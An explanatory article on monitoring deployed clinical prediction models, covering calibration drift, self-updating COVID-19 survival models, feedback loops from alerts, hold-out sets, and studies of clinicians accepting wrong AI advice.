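Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what a doctor should do with an indeterminate result. They suggest separating these results by cause, so that too much missing data prompts a request for more tests. A hospital could also track the weekly share of indeterminate results, since a rise would suggest that patients or records have changed.

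### Silent trials and early signs of drift

Before anyone acts on a system's scores, a hospital can run a silent trial, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that the trial's length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If 2% of patients have the outcome and the hospital wants to see 100 cases, it needs about 5,000 patients. At 50 admissions a day, that takes 100 days, plus the wait for the last outcomes.

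A model that passes this trial can still deteriorate later. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The table gives results before release, in the first six months and afterwards. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

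| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration worsened clearly within six months while the AUROC hardly moved, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the decline late. In the scan-based system, the AUROC fell early too.

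Poor calibration was more closely linked to missing inputs and late data than to changes in patients' age or other demographics. Software can count missing inputs immediately, whereas outcomes took up to eight weeks to reach the record, so a rise in missing inputs can serve as an early warning. However, these are correlations from four anonymous systems, and missing inputs sometimes rose as calibration worsened rather than beforehand.

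Another way to shorten the wait is to track an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model that predicts 30-day survival could monitor how well the model predicts 5-day survival. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes formal statistical tests for changes in both inputs and performance, so that hospitals can tell real changes from chance variation.

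*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) used 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million American veterans to examine a score that predicts whether a veteran will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Among veterans in the top tenth of risk, the share who were admitted or died within that time fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The researchers estimate that there were 18,288 additional false positives over this period.

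Most of this fall probably comes from a lower base rate, not from the score getting worse at ranking veterans by risk. The share of all veterans with the outcome dropped from 3.76% to 2.97%, and the score still flagged about 48% of those who had it. If the score ranks people equally well and still flags a tenth of them, the share of flags that are correct should fall from 18.3% to about 14.5% (18.3 × 2.97 / 3.76). The lower base rate would also explain why retraining the model without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift. The extra false positives still matter to the veterans' health service, which uses the high-risk group to measure quality of care.

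### COVID-19 models that updated themselves

Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, tested automatic updating on COVID-19 patients in New York. They trained their main model on 7,346 patients admitted by 23 April 2020 and used it to predict 28-day survival for 25,677 later patients. Survival rose from 77% in the early months to 89% afterwards.

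After every 500 patients, the software compared predictions with outcomes for the latest 2,000. If the average calibration gap was above 3 percentage points, it adjusted the predictions with the formula

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, and the software fits a and b to the recent patients. It waited 28 days for each patient's outcome before using it, as a live system would have to.

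| Version of the main model | AUROC | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.758 | 11.9 points |
| Only a adjusted | 0.753 | 2.1 points |
| Both a and b adjusted | 0.755 | 1.6 points |
| All coefficients re-estimated | 0.749 | 1.4 points |

The gap of 11.9 points nearly equals the rise in survival, which explains why adjusting a single number removed most of the gap. Across a wide range of treatment thresholds, using the unadjusted model would have led to worse decisions than using no model, even though it still ranked patients about as well as the updated versions. The researchers replayed past records in chronological order, so the study does not show how doctors would respond to a score that is repeatedly corrected.

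### When a successful alert counts as false

Updating a model can do harm when its own alerts have changed the outcomes. Suppose a model correctly predicts that, without extra treatment, 40 of 100 patients would go into septic shock. The alert leads doctors to treat all 100, which halves the number of cases to 20. The model now appears to have predicted twice the true risk. If the hospital recalibrates it, the next 100 such patients get a risk of 20%. Doctors may then decide not to give them the extra treatment, and 40 would go into shock.

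*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a victim of its own success and also describes the opposite problem. In its hypothetical example, a model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Doctors therefore withhold an artificial lung, and the patients die. The retrained model then puts such patients' chance of survival at 0%, and it looks more accurate because the earlier prediction led to those deaths.

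One solution is to check the model only on untreated patients, though this group changes as doctors come to trust the alerts and treat more high-risk patients, even if the model stays the same. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that the check can still work by comparing untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time. This requires that the doctors' choice of whom to treat either depends only on recorded information or introduces a bias that stays constant. For example, doctors may recognise and treat the sickest patients at a predicted risk of 40%, so that only 30% of the untreated ones fall ill. If that figure later rises to 40%, something has changed. If doctors treat almost everyone with a high score, the method has few untreated high-scoring patients to compare.

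Randomisation needs fewer assumptions. A hospital can calculate scores for everyone but hide them for a random group, called a hold-out set, whose outcomes the alerts cannot affect. It can then measure the scores' accuracy in the hold-out set and compare the two groups to see whether the alerts help. Sjövall and Persson (2022), in *41st International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, describe a Swedish trial of this kind with 305 intensive care patients.

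Patients in the hidden group, called a hold-out set, may miss a useful warning. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) still argues that hold-out sets are generally necessary for updating a model safely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that they can be difficult to set up and describes software intended to detect whether the model itself caused a change in the data.

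Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomising whole wards or hospitals, which measures the effect on patients directly but can take years. They also recommend models that predict a patient's risk under each possible treatment. Treatment prompted by an alert then no longer contradicts the prediction, because the model forecasts risk for treated patients separately. Such models ideally need data from randomised trials, since in ordinary records the treated patients may have been sicker before treatment.

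### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to reject bad predictions, but people tend to accept automated advice even when they have evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

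Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those with unaltered advice. The score covers all six cases, so the difference on the three with faulty advice was probably larger. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted the advice.

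In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help radiologists diagnose more accurately. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans, either without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which was an old model by then.

| Advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy | How often the advice was right | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
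|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Some of the gain may have come from better advice. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but not when the researchers compared only the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. Some radiologists might also have made the same mistake without any advice.

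Visual explanations don't guarantee that people will spot an AI's mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays saw an AI's yes-or-no verdict and a heatmap of the areas behind it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

A separate warning about the advice may work better than an explanation from the system that gave it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. Their reasoning scores were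 7.6 points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which cue helped. For a risk score, a list of imputed inputs could serve as a similar warning.

Making clinicians more suspicious can also lead them to reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of a disease of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experiments may also not show how alert clinicians are in practice, because the AI is wrong so often in them. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, and for half the cases in both ChatGPT trials. Doctors have less reason to be on guard if only one alert in a hundred is wrong, and they may start to ignore correct alerts if most are false alarms.
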